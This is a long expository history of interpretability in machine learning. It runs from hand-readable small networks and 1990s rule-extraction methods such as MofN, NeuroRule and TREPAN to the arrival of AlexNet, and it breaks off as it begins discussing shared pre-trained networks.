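# From small transparent models to large shared pre-trained networks, and the interpretability problem this created

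## How did people understand machine-learned models before 2012?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program gets its behaviour from examples. To make a program that recognises faces, for instance, a programmer supplies several thousand pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until most of its answers are right. The result is a model. Because nobody wrote the rule it follows, anyone who wants to know that rule has to work it out afterwards. The research field that tries to do this is called interpretability.

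Alan Turing wrote in 1950 that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) places this remark near the start of the subject. This problem stayed manageable for some decades because most models were small and most researchers built their own. Between 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, and 2019, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, much of the field moved to a few very large networks that others had trained. The methods used to understand small models no longer gave usable results on these networks.

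### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network consists of many copies of one simple computing unit, the neuron. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more fixed number (the bias), and puts the total through a curve. With inputs y₁, y₂ and so on, and the curve that was usual in the 1980s, this comes to:

total: x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b

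output: 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The curve converts any total to a value between 0 and 1. The bias sets a threshold. With a bias of −1, the output is above one half only when the weighted inputs add up to more than 1.

A neuron in a spam filter might have two inputs. The first is 1 if the message contains the word "prize", and the second is 1 if the sender is in the user's address book. Their weights are 3 and −4, and the bias is −1. A prize announcement from a stranger gives 3 − 1 = 2, which the sigmoid curve turns into 0.88. The same announcement from a friend gives 3 − 4 − 1 = −2, which becomes 0.12. Anyone can read this neuron because both inputs have names and there are only three numbers.

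Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, and the output layer holds the answer. Neurons in the hidden layers between them take their inputs from the layers below. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input, and a layer's representation of that input is the list of its neurons' activations. Without the curve that neurons apply to their weighted sums, any stack of layers could do no more than a single weighted sum.

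Training starts from small random weights. For each example, the procedure measures the error between the outputs y and the desired outputs d, typically as half the sum of (y − d)². It then computes how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Backpropagation computes all these error changes efficiently by working backwards from the output layer. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) made the method popular. The training examples specify what the output neurons should produce but not what the hidden neurons should represent, which causes most of the difficulty in interpreting networks.

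### Models built for one task

Many systems built before 2012 left much less to training. Researchers picked a task, decided which properties of the data, or features, ought to matter for it, and wrote code to measure them. Devising these features is called feature engineering. A fairly simple learning method, such as a linear model (one weighted sum), a small network or a decision tree, then combined the features into an answer.

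A decision tree is a series of forks, each comparing one input with a threshold. The standard method for growing one, CART, dates from 1984. It tries thresholds on every input and keeps the split that leaves the least mixed groups. It measures how mixed a group is as 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in the group, so a group with only one class scores zero. It then splits each new group the same way. Bau's example of a readable tree is START, a triage procedure simple enough for ambulance crews to memorise and apply in seconds.

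*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a period when each study built its own ad-hoc model. These models were seldom shared between studies, but they were generally more transparent than later ones. The paper attributes part of that transparency to feature engineering.

The face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles in a picture. A learning algorithm called AdaBoost selects a small number of these comparisons from more than 160,000 candidates. It finds the threshold for each candidate that best separates faces from other pictures, keeps the candidates with the fewest errors, and searches again with more weight on the pictures that are still misclassified. A tutorial from OpenCV, an open-source vision library, explains that the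 first comparison selected relies on the region of the eyes often being darker than the nose and cheeks, and the second on the eyes being darker than the bridge of the nose. Training selected the comparisons, but people had defined all the candidates, so each one already had a plain description.

The language example is coreference, the task of working out whether two phrases, such as "the carmaker" and "Toyota", refer to the same thing. Earlier programs used hand-written rules, and their developers struggled to combine evidence for and against a match and to put the rules in a workable order. *Using Decision Trees* describes RESOLVE, a 1995 system that used a decision tree instead. Its phrases came from one collection of English news articles about business joint ventures. A person doing the same task would check whether the phrases share a word, whether both are plural, or whether one abbreviates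 the other. A tree that tests properties like these can be read as a list of reasons. When Soon, Lim and Ng took up the problem in 2001, in *A Machine Learning Approach to Coreference Resolution of Noun Phrases*, they trained their own model on another small annotated collection, as was normal then.

Much of a small model's readability came from inputs that people could understand. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the Alignment Forum, compares two small decision trees for handwritten digits. One uses hand-made features, and near the bottom it separates 7s from 4s by the number of corners, which makes sense because a 4 has more. The other uses the raw picture, a list of 784 grey values. It has the same number of nodes and is clearly more accurate, at 50%, but nobody can tell from looking at it why it splits on those particular pixels.

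### What "transparent" meant

People called most of these models transparent, a word that covered at least three properties that do not always occur together. The inputs may have names a person understands, a person may be able to follow the computation step by step from one input to its output, or the whole model may be small enough to hold in mind.

The distinctions draw on Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton calls a model "decomposable" if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which excludes models with anonymous inputs. A model is "simulatable" if a person can contemplate all of it at once, or work through it by hand in a reasonable time. A model can meet the second of these conditions without meeting the first. In a balanced decision tree with 1,024 end points, any single case passes only ten forks, and a person could follow it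 in a minute, but the whole tree has 1,023 forks, too many for anyone to hold in mind.

The pedestrian detector of Dalal and Triggs (2005), in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection*, shows named inputs and sheer size in the same model. It measures how strongly the edges in each small patch of a picture run in each of nine directions, and a linear classifier weighs the results. The lecture slides *Histogram of Oriented Gradients (HOG)* work out the count for one window of 64 by 128 pixels: 15 × 7 overlapping blocks, four patches in each, nine directions per patch, so 3,780 numbers. Each has a perfectly good name, along the lines of "near-vertical edges at the upper left", and the computation is a single weighted sum. Understanding why the detector fires on one picture still means looking at several thousand small contributions. (Whether the old models as a group deserved their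 reputation is a separate argument.)

### Reading the weights of small networks

Neural networks with hidden layers were harder to understand because their hidden neurons had no names. Rumelhart and colleagues looked at the weights after training and tried to describe what each neuron did.

Their simplest example has six inputs in a row, each 0 or 1, two hidden neurons and one output neuron, which should be on when the row reads the same in both directions. No single input gives any evidence of symmetry, so the network needs its hidden layer. Rumelhart and colleagues trained it with 1,425 passes through the 64 possible rows and printed every weight. The weights into one hidden neuron are 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2, so mirror positions have weights of the same size and opposite signs. On the row 1 0 1 1 0 1, the contributions are 14.2 + 7.2 − 7.2 − 14.2 = 0. The hidden neuron has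 a negative bias and stays off, and the output neuron, which has a positive bias, comes on. If the last digit changes to 0, the total is 14.2, and the hidden neuron comes on and suppresses the output. The other hidden neuron has nearly the same weights with the signs reversed, so it responds to rows whose total is negative. The three weight sizes are in a ratio of about 1 : 2 : 4, so each of the eight possible left halves gives a different total, which only its own mirror image can cancel. This explains the whole model, and a person can check it by hand.

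Their other network stored two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with twelve people each. The facts were triples, such as (Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer), and the network had to produce the third item from the first two. Each person and each relationship had its own input neuron, so the inputs contained no information about anyone's age, nationality or place in the family. The 24 person inputs fed six hidden neurons, the 12 relationship inputs fed another six, and two further hidden layers led to 24 outputs. The network's layer sizes imply fewer than 600 connections.

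To read the network, the researchers drew the weights from all 24 people into each of the six person neurons as rectangles, white for positive and black for negative, with larger areas for larger weights. Neuron 1 separated the English from the Italians, neuron 2 tracked generation, and neuron 6 tracked the branch of the family. Most of the other neurons ignored nationality, so an English person and their Italian counterpart had nearly the same representation, and what the network learned about one family carried over to the other. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gives a fuller account. The middle generation appeared as an intermediate activation of neuron 2, although nothing in the data stated that there were three generations. None of the six person neurons encoded sex, which surprised Hinton at first. This was probably because the relationship already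 determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always female), and one of the six relationship neurons did nothing except predict that sex.

The researchers partly checked these readings by training the network on 100 of the 104 possible triples and testing it on the other four. In two runs from different random weights, it got four right and then three. That fits the idea that the hidden neurons had captured the structure of the families, though eight answers are not many. Hinton also reports that the researchers altered the training to make the weights easier to interpret, so the network was readable partly by design. After every update they shrank each weight by 0.2%, so that only useful weights stayed large, and they trained for 1,500 passes, where 573 would have been enough without the shrinking.

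Mueller and colleagues call the 1986 paper arguably the first study in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network to find out how it produces its behaviour. That description seems fair. They also say that Rumelhart and colleagues inspected every activation and weight and labelled the rules these encoded, which fits the symmetry network better than the family-tree network. In the latter, they labelled only three of the six person neurons and none of the twelve neurons in the central layer. A good part of the network therefore had no description in words, even though it had named inputs, simple arithmetic and only a few hundred weights.

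### Distributed representations

In a local representation, each neuron stands for one thing. In a distributed representation, a pattern of activation over many neurons stands for each thing, and each neuron takes part in the patterns for many things. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) acknowledge in *Distributed Representations* that local representations are easier to understand, because whoever built the network knows what each part is for.

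They illustrate the difference with a network that maps 20 three-letter words to their meanings through 20 hidden neurons. The network could have used one neuron per word, but after training each word involved many hidden neurons and each neuron contributed to many words, so no neuron stood for a single word. The intact network was right 99.9% of the time. Removing one hidden neuron didn't eliminate any word but slightly raised errors on several words at once. In 10,000 tests with a neuron missing, the network failed 140 times, and 83 of those failures produced exactly the meaning of another word.

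Sharing neurons in this way can make a representation more precise, so networks are unlikely to do it by accident. Suppose that n on-off neurons record the position of a dot, and that each comes on when the dot is inside its own circular zone. The pattern of activations changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a zone, so precision depends on the number of edges, and large overlapping zones provide more of them than small ones. In a space of k dimensions, precision grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), where r is the radius of the zones. With six dimensions, doubling the radius makes each neuron less specific but multiplies the precision of the combined pattern by 32. Hinton and colleagues add that this works only when few things are present at once, because several things in the same zones are hard to tell apart.

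Individual neurons in a distributed representation can still have readable meanings. The family-tree network represents each person as a pattern over six neurons, yet neuron 1 has a simple meaning. One plausible reason for the contrast is that the families contain regularities we have words for, such as nationality and generation, whereas the researchers assigned the meanings of the 20 words at random, which left nothing systematic to find. Hinton suggested listing the people for whom a neuron is active instead of asking what the neuron means. Such a list exists for any neuron, whether or not there happens to be a word for the people on it.

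Smolensky, in *Proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), turned the point into a general hypothesis. It held that the concepts people consciously use correspond to complex patterns over many units, and that individual units do not stand for such concepts. Only a description at the level of the units could be complete and precise, so a description in terms of concepts would be incomplete, informal or approximate. Smolensky was writing about human intuition and expected serious evidence on the approach to be at least a decade away. From about 1990, researchers began writing algorithms to turn trained networks into rules. If the hypothesis was right, rules stated in terms of such concepts could not describe the networks completely and precisely.

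## How were rules extracted from small neural networks?

Rule extraction turns a trained network into if-then rules, or a decision tree, that imitate its answers. Part of the demand for it came from experience with expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules written by people. A medical expert system can show a doctor which rules led to a diagnosis, whereas a network gives only the diagnosis. In a chapter of *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks*, edited by Dybowski and Gant (2001), Andrews, Tickle and Diederich write that experience with expert systems had shown that even limited explanations were crucial for users to accept a system.

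*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the field to Gallant, who in the late 1980s used a neural network as the knowledge base of an expert system and wrote a routine that explained its conclusions as rules. Most methods followed in the 1990s. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers and found that the methods mostly suit networks with few hidden layers.

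### Types of method and criteria for the rules

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle sorted the methods in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995), mainly by how much each one uses the inside of the network. A decompositional method describes each hidden and output neuron with a rule and then combines the rules. A pedagogical method feeds in examples, records the network's answers and fits rules to them, without looking inside the network. An eclectic method examines the weights, but only to help find rules that link the inputs directly to the outputs.

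The survey also established four criteria for extracted rules, which the three researchers define again in their later chapter. Accuracy is the share of unseen examples that the rules classify correctly. Fidelity is how often the rules give the same answer as the network. Comprehensibility is a count of the rules and of the conditions in each rule. Consistency means that repeated runs on the same network produce the same rules. Zhou instead defines consistency as agreement between rules from separate training sessions, which is a harder test because each session can produce a different network. Counting conditions is a crude way to measure comprehensibility, because three conditions on a patient's symptoms score the same as three conditions on anonymous pixels, which are harder to understand.

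Accuracy and fidelity can also conflict. If a network is right on 90% of examples, rules with perfect fidelity are also right on 90%, so more accurate rules must disagree with the network somewhere. Zhou concludes that researchers had confused two goals. They should ignore fidelity if they want a good classifier that people can read, and ignore accuracy if they want to know how the network works. Many papers of the 1990s reported both figures and treated both as merits.

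### M-of-N rules

The most direct decompositional method lists, for each neuron, every combination of inputs that is sure to switch it on. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this SUBSET. It assumes that every activation is close to 0 or 1, so a link contributes either its full weight or nothing. The method then only has to find sets of weights whose sum exceeds the neuron's threshold whatever the values of the other inputs.

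One of their examples is a neuron with inputs B, C, D and E. The first three have equal weights, and E has the same weight with a minus sign. SUBSET produces four separate rules for it, but one rule covers them all: the neuron is on if at least three of the conditions B, C, D and not-E are true. This is an M-of-N rule, with M = 3 and N = 4.

A neuron with equal weights always has an M-of-N rule: it comes on when at least M of its N inputs are on. If k inputs are on and each has weight w, their sum is wk, so only the number of active inputs matters. The neuron comes on when wk exceeds its threshold θ, so M is the smallest whole number above θ/w. A link of weight −w from x can be replaced by a link of weight w from not-x if the threshold is raised by w, because −w·x equals w·(1 − x) − w. When M equals N, the rule is an ordinary "and", and when M is 1, it is an "or". For values of M in between,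 one rule can replace many ordinary rules, as a 5-of-10 rule stands for 252 combinations of five conditions.

Trained weights are seldom exactly equal, so Towell and Shavlik's algorithm, MofN, first groups each neuron's incoming links by similar weight and gives every link its group's average. It then removes groups that don't affect whether the neuron comes on, retrains the thresholds while keeping the weights fixed, and writes out a rule for each neuron. In their example, a neuron has one group of three links with weight 6.1 and another of four links with weight 1.1. One strong link and all four weak ones total 10.5, while two strong links alone total 12.2. With a threshold between those two values, the weak links never matter, and the rule is "two of the three strong inputs".

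Sometimes two groups of conditions remain. In another example, a neuron turns on when 5.1 times the number of true conditions among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, is more than 10. The algorithm splits this into three rules. The neuron turns on if at least two conditions in the first group are true, if at least one in the first and two in the second are true, or if all three in the second are true. If the split would take more than five rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted sum, and the reader has to calculate it.

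Towell and Shavlik tested the method on DNA tasks, one of which was to recognise promoters, short stretches where the copying of a gene begins, from 57 consecutive letters of the sequence. They translated rules from the biological literature into a network, trained it on 106 examples and then extracted rules from it. The original rules required every listed letter to match and recognised no promoters. Several of the extracted rules accept a partial match, such as any three of five particular letters. This suits the biology, because a protein can attach to the DNA at several places and needs only some of them.

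The MofN rules gave the same answer as the network on 99% of the promoter training examples, compared with 87% for SUBSET's rules. On a second task, finding the boundaries of the pieces that cells cut out of a gene's message, the figures were 93% and 86%. SUBSET also needed 322 rules for one task and 364 for the other. However, on the examples that the network got wrong, the MofN rules agreed with it only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for the gene boundaries. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes weak links that had fitted accidents in the training data. Removing them is desirable in a classifier, but anyone trying to explain the network's mistakes needs those links.

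Their hidden neurons also had names, which is unusual. Each neuron had begun as a rule about a region of the DNA, and the researchers assumed that training had not changed its meaning much. They checked trained networks and found that the meanings were usually stable. When a network starts from random weights, its hidden neurons have no such names, so a reader can't understand a rule about hidden neuron 3 without another rule for what activates that neuron.

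### A complete example: NeuroRule

*NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) starts from random weights and allows hidden neurons to have a few values instead of only on and off. Its main example is small enough to follow from the data to the final rules.

The data describe 1,000 invented people by salary, commission, age, education, make of car, postal area, house value, years of house ownership and size of loan. A formula from an earlier database benchmark, Function 2, puts a person in Group A in any of these cases:

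- under 40, with a salary from 50,000 to 100,000
- from 40 to 59, with a salary from 75,000 to 125,000
- 60 or over, with a salary from 25,000 to 75,000

Everyone else belongs to Group B. Commission doesn't appear in the formula, but it depends on salary. People who earn 75,000 or more get no commission, and the rest get at least 10,000. The other six attributes are irrelevant. The generator also perturbed the data by 5%.

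Lu and colleagues cut each numerical attribute into intervals and gave the network one on-off input per interval. Salary has six inputs. One is always on, and the others turn on at 25,000, 50,000, 75,000, 100,000 and 125,000, so a salary of 60,000 turns on three. The nine attributes take 86 inputs, and an 87th that is always 1 supplies the bias. With four hidden neurons and two outputs, the paper's formula gives 4 × (87 + 2) = 356 links, though Lu and colleagues report 386.

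**Training and pruning.** The hidden neurons use a curve that runs from −1 to 1. Training minimises the classification error plus a penalty for each weight w:

ε₁ · βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂ · w²

The first part levels off as w grows, so a few large weights add a smaller penalty than many medium-sized ones. Training therefore shrinks most weights towards zero. The second part stops the large weights from growing without limit.

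The algorithm then deletes links that cannot change an answer. Take a link of weight w from an input to a hidden neuron, and let v be the largest weight from that neuron to an output. Since the input is 0 or 1, deleting the link changes the hidden neuron's activation by at most |w|, and the total reaching the output by at most |vw|. The slope of the output curve is at most one quarter, so the output changes by at most |vw|/4. If |vw| is no more than 4η₂, the output changes by no more than η₂. An output that was within η₁ of its target therefore stays on the correct side of one half as long as η₁ + η₂ is below 0.5.

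If no link passes this test, the algorithm deletes the one with the smallest product anyway. It retrains the network after each round and continues as long as accuracy stays above 90%. In this example 17 links survived, together with three hidden neurons and seven inputs, and the network was still right on 96.3% of the training data. The inputs for all six irrelevant attributes had gone. The surviving connections were:

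| Hidden neuron | Inputs still connected |
|---|---|
| 1 | salary at least 125,000; any commission; age at least 40; age at least 60 |
| 2 | salary at least 100,000; age at least 40 |
| 3 | salary at least 25,000; salary at least 50,000; any commission; age at least 40; age at least 60 |

A hidden neuron's activation can still be any number between −1 and 1, so the next step groups each neuron's activations into a few values. The algorithm goes through the training examples in order. An activation joins the nearest cluster if it lies within 0.6 of it, and otherwise starts a new one. The algorithm then replaces each activation with the average of its cluster. If this makes the network too inaccurate, the algorithm repeats the clustering with a smaller distance. Here 0.6 was small enough. The resulting values were −1, 0 and 1 for neuron 1, 0 and 1 for neuron 2, and −1, 0.24 and 1 for neuron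 3.

That leaves 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 possible states of the hidden layer, and Lu and colleagues computed the network's output for each:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output for Group A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.92 | A |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | B |
| −1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.01 | B |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | A |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | B |
| −1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.93 | A |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.00 | B |
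| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.00 | B |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.89 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | B |
| 1 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.00 | B |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.18 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | B |
| 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.00 | B |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 1.00 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 | B |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.18 | B |

**From hidden neurons to inputs.** Five of the 18 states give Group A, and three conditions cover them:

- neuron 2 is 0 and neuron 3 is −1
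- neuron 1 is −1, neuron 2 is 1 and neuron 3 is −1
- neuron 1 is −1, neuron 2 is 0 and neuron 3 is 0.24

The algorithm then finds which inputs produce these values. Neuron 1 is −1 for anyone with a commission, and for people aged 40 to 59 who earn less than 125,000. Neuron 2 is 0 for people under 40 who earn less than 100,000, and 1 for everyone else. Neuron 3 is −1 for anyone without a commission, and for people aged 60 or over who earn at least 25,000.

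The last step substitutes these descriptions into the three conditions. When neuron 2 is 0 and neuron 3 is −1, the person is under 40, earns less than 100,000, and either has no commission or is at least 60. Nobody is both under 40 and at least 60, so one rule remains. The condition with neuron 2 at 1 offers two ways to satisfy each of its three parts, which makes eight combinations. Four contradict themselves, for example by requiring a commission and no commission, and the other four reduce to two rules. The condition with neuron 3 at 0.24 adds one more. The result is:

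1. Salary below 100,000, no commission, age under 40: Group A.
2. Salary at least 25,000, some commission, age 60 or over: Group A.
3. Salary below 125,000, no commission, age 40 to 59: Group A.
4. Salary from 50,000 to below 100,000, age under 40: Group A.
5. Anyone else: Group B.

Anyone with no commission earns at least 75,000, so rules 2, 3 and 4 are the three cases of Function 2, and rule 4 already covers everyone covered by rule 1. For example, for a 35-year-old with a salary of 60,000 and a commission, the hidden neurons take the values −1, 0 and 0.24, and the output is 0.93, which rule 4 explains.

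Lu and colleagues gave the same data to C4.5, a standard program for growing decision trees, and used its companion C4.5rules to convert the tree into 18 rules, eight for Group A and ten for Group B. NeuroRule assigns cases to Group B by default, so the fairer comparison is its four rules against C4.5's eight for Group A. Some of C4.5's rules also contained conditions unrelated to the formula, such as a house value of no more than 705,560 or a loan above 237,756. On test data, C4.5 was right 96% of the time and the pruned network 100%.

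The choice of intervals helped NeuroRule considerably. Every threshold in Function 2 falls exactly on the edge of an interval that Lu and colleagues had chosen, so the network only had to select the right inputs. C4.5 had to estimate the thresholds from the raw numbers, and it put one at 98,469 instead of 100,000. The inputs also had plain meanings from the start, so the final substitution produced rules about salary and age.

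The results also depended on the data coming from a short rule. Function 4 also uses education, with different salary limits at different levels, and NeuroRule produced five rules for it that did not match the formula. On 1,000 test cases, two of the rules were always right, but another two were wrong for about one in six of the people they put in Group A. Across the eight functions that Lu and colleagues report, the pruned networks were more accurate than C4.5 on three, equal on one and less accurate on four. These results don't support the paper's opening claim that the extracted rules usually make fewer errors than those from decision trees. *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction* (Setiono and Liu, 1995) more modestly describes the two kinds of rules as comparable in accuracy and size.

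Pruning and the use of a single hidden layer made rule extraction manageable. After pruning, neuron 1 has four on-off inputs, so it can receive at most 16 input patterns, whereas 86 inputs would allow 2⁸⁶. Because there is only one hidden layer, one round of substitution is enough to express rules about the hidden neurons in terms of the inputs. When a hidden neuron still has too many links after pruning, Lu and colleagues train another small network to imitate it, prune that network and extract rules from it, repeating the process if necessary. They needed this step for a genetics problem with 60 attributes, but not for most of their other problems.

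### TREPAN

A pedagogical method extracts rules without using the network's weights. The best known is TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) describe in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It grows a decision tree from the network's outputs and can query the network any number of times.

In an ordinary decision tree, each fork divides the training data, so the forks near the bottom rest on very few examples. TREPAN avoids this problem by generating new examples whenever it runs short. To choose a fork deep in the tree, it generates examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that point, uses the network to classify them, and considers at least 1,000 cases in total. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so some of the generated examples may be combinations that never occur in practice.

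TREPAN always extends the unfinished branch with the highest score, which is the share of examples that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. A branch that 40% of examples reach, with 20% disagreement, scores 0.08, so TREPAN extends it before a branch that 10% reach with 50% disagreement, which scores 0.05. At each fork, the algorithm finds the best single condition and then tries to improve it by adding conditions one at a time, so the fork can be an M-of-N rule. Growth stops when the branches are almost pure or the tree reaches a size limit, which was 15 forks in the experiments.

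Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 neurons. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, find promoters, find the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predict the party of US Congress members from their votes.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Forks in TREPAN tree | Forks in C4.5 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
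| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congress votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The fork counts somewhat understate the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because one of its forks can contain several conditions. Its tree for promoters had fewer forks than C4.5's but about twice as many conditions.

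Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if they work in unrelated ways, so the fidelity figures should be compared with a baseline. If the network and the tree for Congress votes made their mistakes independently, they would agree about 84% of the time. The measured 95.9% is well above that, so the tree captured something particular to the network. For promoters, independent mistakes would give about 81% agreement, and the measured figure is 85.7%. That tree classifies promoters fairly well, but it is weak evidence of how the network recognises them.

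Craven and Shavlik point out that TREPAN places no requirements on a network's architecture or training, and that it would work just as well on other kinds of opaque model. This generality also limits what it can explain. TREPAN cannot distinguish between two networks that compute identical answers in different ways, and its tree does not describe how either network computes them.

### Validity interval analysis

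Distributed representations are the hardest case for decompositional methods, because a rule for a single neuron then has no clear content, and rounding its activation may destroy the pattern it belongs to. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, therefore analysed the network as a whole. The method still uses the weights, but it does not try to say what any hidden neuron means. (Zhou counts it as pedagogical, which fits the rules it produces better than the way it finds them.)

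The method proves rules by contradiction. For example, the spam-filter neuron described earlier has weights of 3 for "prize" and −4 for a known sender, and a bias of −1. To prove the rule that a message from a known sender never counts as spam, we assume that one does. The neuron's output must then be at least one half, so its total must be at least 0. But with a known sender the total is 3x − 5, where x is the "prize" input and lies between 0 and 1, so the total can't be more than −2. This contradicts the assumption, so the rule holds for every message.

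In a larger network, Thrun gives each neuron an interval in which its activation must lie. The input intervals come from the rule's conditions, and the output interval contains the values that would make the rule false. The algorithm then narrows the intervals by working forwards and backwards through the network, using the possible activations in each layer to limit those in the next or previous one. It does this with linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under given limits. If any interval becomes empty, no input can break the rule, which proves it. To find general rules, Thrun starts from a single example, for which the rule is trivially true, and widens its input intervals step by step as long as the rule can still be proved.

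Rules that pass this test have perfect fidelity wherever they apply, which neither MofN nor TREPAN guarantees, but it is difficult to cover all the inputs. Thrun trained a network with five hidden neurons to predict the position of a robot arm's tip from its joint angles, then looked for rules that separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. Under one rule, a position is safe if the second joint is at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3 degrees. This rule alone covered 17.1% of all positions, but the rules became narrower and narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions. Thrun writes that 11 rules covered more than half of the space, but the table of results gives 30.2% for the first ten rules and 47.8% for the first hundred. Coverage reached 84.4% after 10,000 rules.

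Some of this comes from the method, which examines one layer of weights at a time. This makes its intervals wider than they need to be, and it can fail to prove a rule that is true. Its rules also describe boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each joint, and no finite number of boxes can exactly fill a region with a curved edge. Better techniques could reduce both problems, but Thrun doubted that any technique would turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules, and wrote that networks are "their own best description". The robot arm supports his view, because 10,000 rules did not describe all the behaviour of a network that, judging by its layer sizes, had about 50 weights and biases.

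## What changed between AlexNet in 2012 and GPT-2 in 2019?

Mueller and colleagues date the end of the home-made models to 2012. They write that researchers moved over the following years to a common set of larger, more capable and more opaque networks, described as "shared scientific artifacts". Their sequence starts with AlexNet, continues with word embeddings (fixed lists of numbers that stand for words) and deeper image networks, and reaches the language models BERT and GPT-2 at the end of the decade.

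Between 2012 and 2019, networks grew, researchers began to train them on a general objective before any particular task, and they published the trained weights for others to use. The changes did not happen all at once. AlexNet was a very large network trained for one narrow task. Word embeddings had a general objective and many users, but a simpler design than earlier language networks. The language models of 2018 and 2019 combined all three changes.

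### A very large network for one task

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) introduced AlexNet, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet pictures, which online workers had labelled by hand. Training adjusted the network to make the correct label as probable as possible. The network received raw pixel colours, 150,528 numbers per picture, so nobody had to design features such as the edge counts in Dalal and Triggs's pedestrian detector.

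The first five of AlexNet's eight layers are convolutional. Each neuron in these layers takes its input from a small patch of the picture, and neurons at different positions share one set of weights, so the layer detects the same pattern everywhere. The first layer has 96 such sets, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, and applies each one at 55 × 55 positions, so its 290,400 neurons use fewer than 35,000 different weights. Every neuron in the last three layers takes input from the whole layer below, and these layers contain most of the network's weights. In total, AlexNet has about 60 million weights and 650,000 neurons.

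The function that neurons apply to their weighted sums also changed. AlexNet's hidden neurons output max(0, x), which is zero when the weighted sum x is negative and x otherwise. In a small test, a network with this function learned six times faster than one with an S-shaped function. However, activations no longer had an upper limit, and SUBSET had relied on all activations being close to 0 or 1.

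With 60 million weights, AlexNet could easily memorise its training data. One label out of 1,000 carries about 10 bits of information, so the 1.2 million labels supply about 12 million bits, too few to determine the weights. Krizhevsky and his co-authors enlarged the data with shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in a layer for each training example, so that no neuron can rely on particular others. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors.

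In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program could name five categories for each picture, and its answer counted as an error if the correct category was not among them. The winning entry had an error rate of 15.3%, and the runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%. The winning score came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, though people often quote it alongside the 60 million weights of one. The single network described above had an error rate of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

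The team pre-trained two of the seven networks on all 15 million labelled ImageNet pictures, in 22,000 categories, and then fine-tuned them on the contest data. One of these networks, which had an extra layer, reached an error rate of 16.6% by itself. The pre-training still relied on labels that people had supplied, and it was meant to improve the score in the same contest. The team did not use unsupervised pre-training, which needs no labels, although they expected it to help.

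Bau calls AlexNet an "earthquake" for interpretable machine learning because it persuaded practitioners to accept many layers of internal variables that nobody had designed to be readable. By Bau's account, readable models had already lost some ground in the late 1990s, when advocates of decision trees for language modelling found that, as data grew, models based on counts of short word sequences did better.

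According to a prologue to the 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, a leading computer vision conference had once rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. AlexNet answered doubts about the accuracy of neural networks, but the complaint about insight still applied, because its weights gave researchers no design they could follow by hand.

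### Reusing the layers for other tasks

AlexNet's makers built it to classify ImageNet pictures, and it became a shared representation only when other researchers reused its layers for other purposes. Mueller and colleagues simplify this history when they describe AlexNet as the first large-scale pre-trained network.

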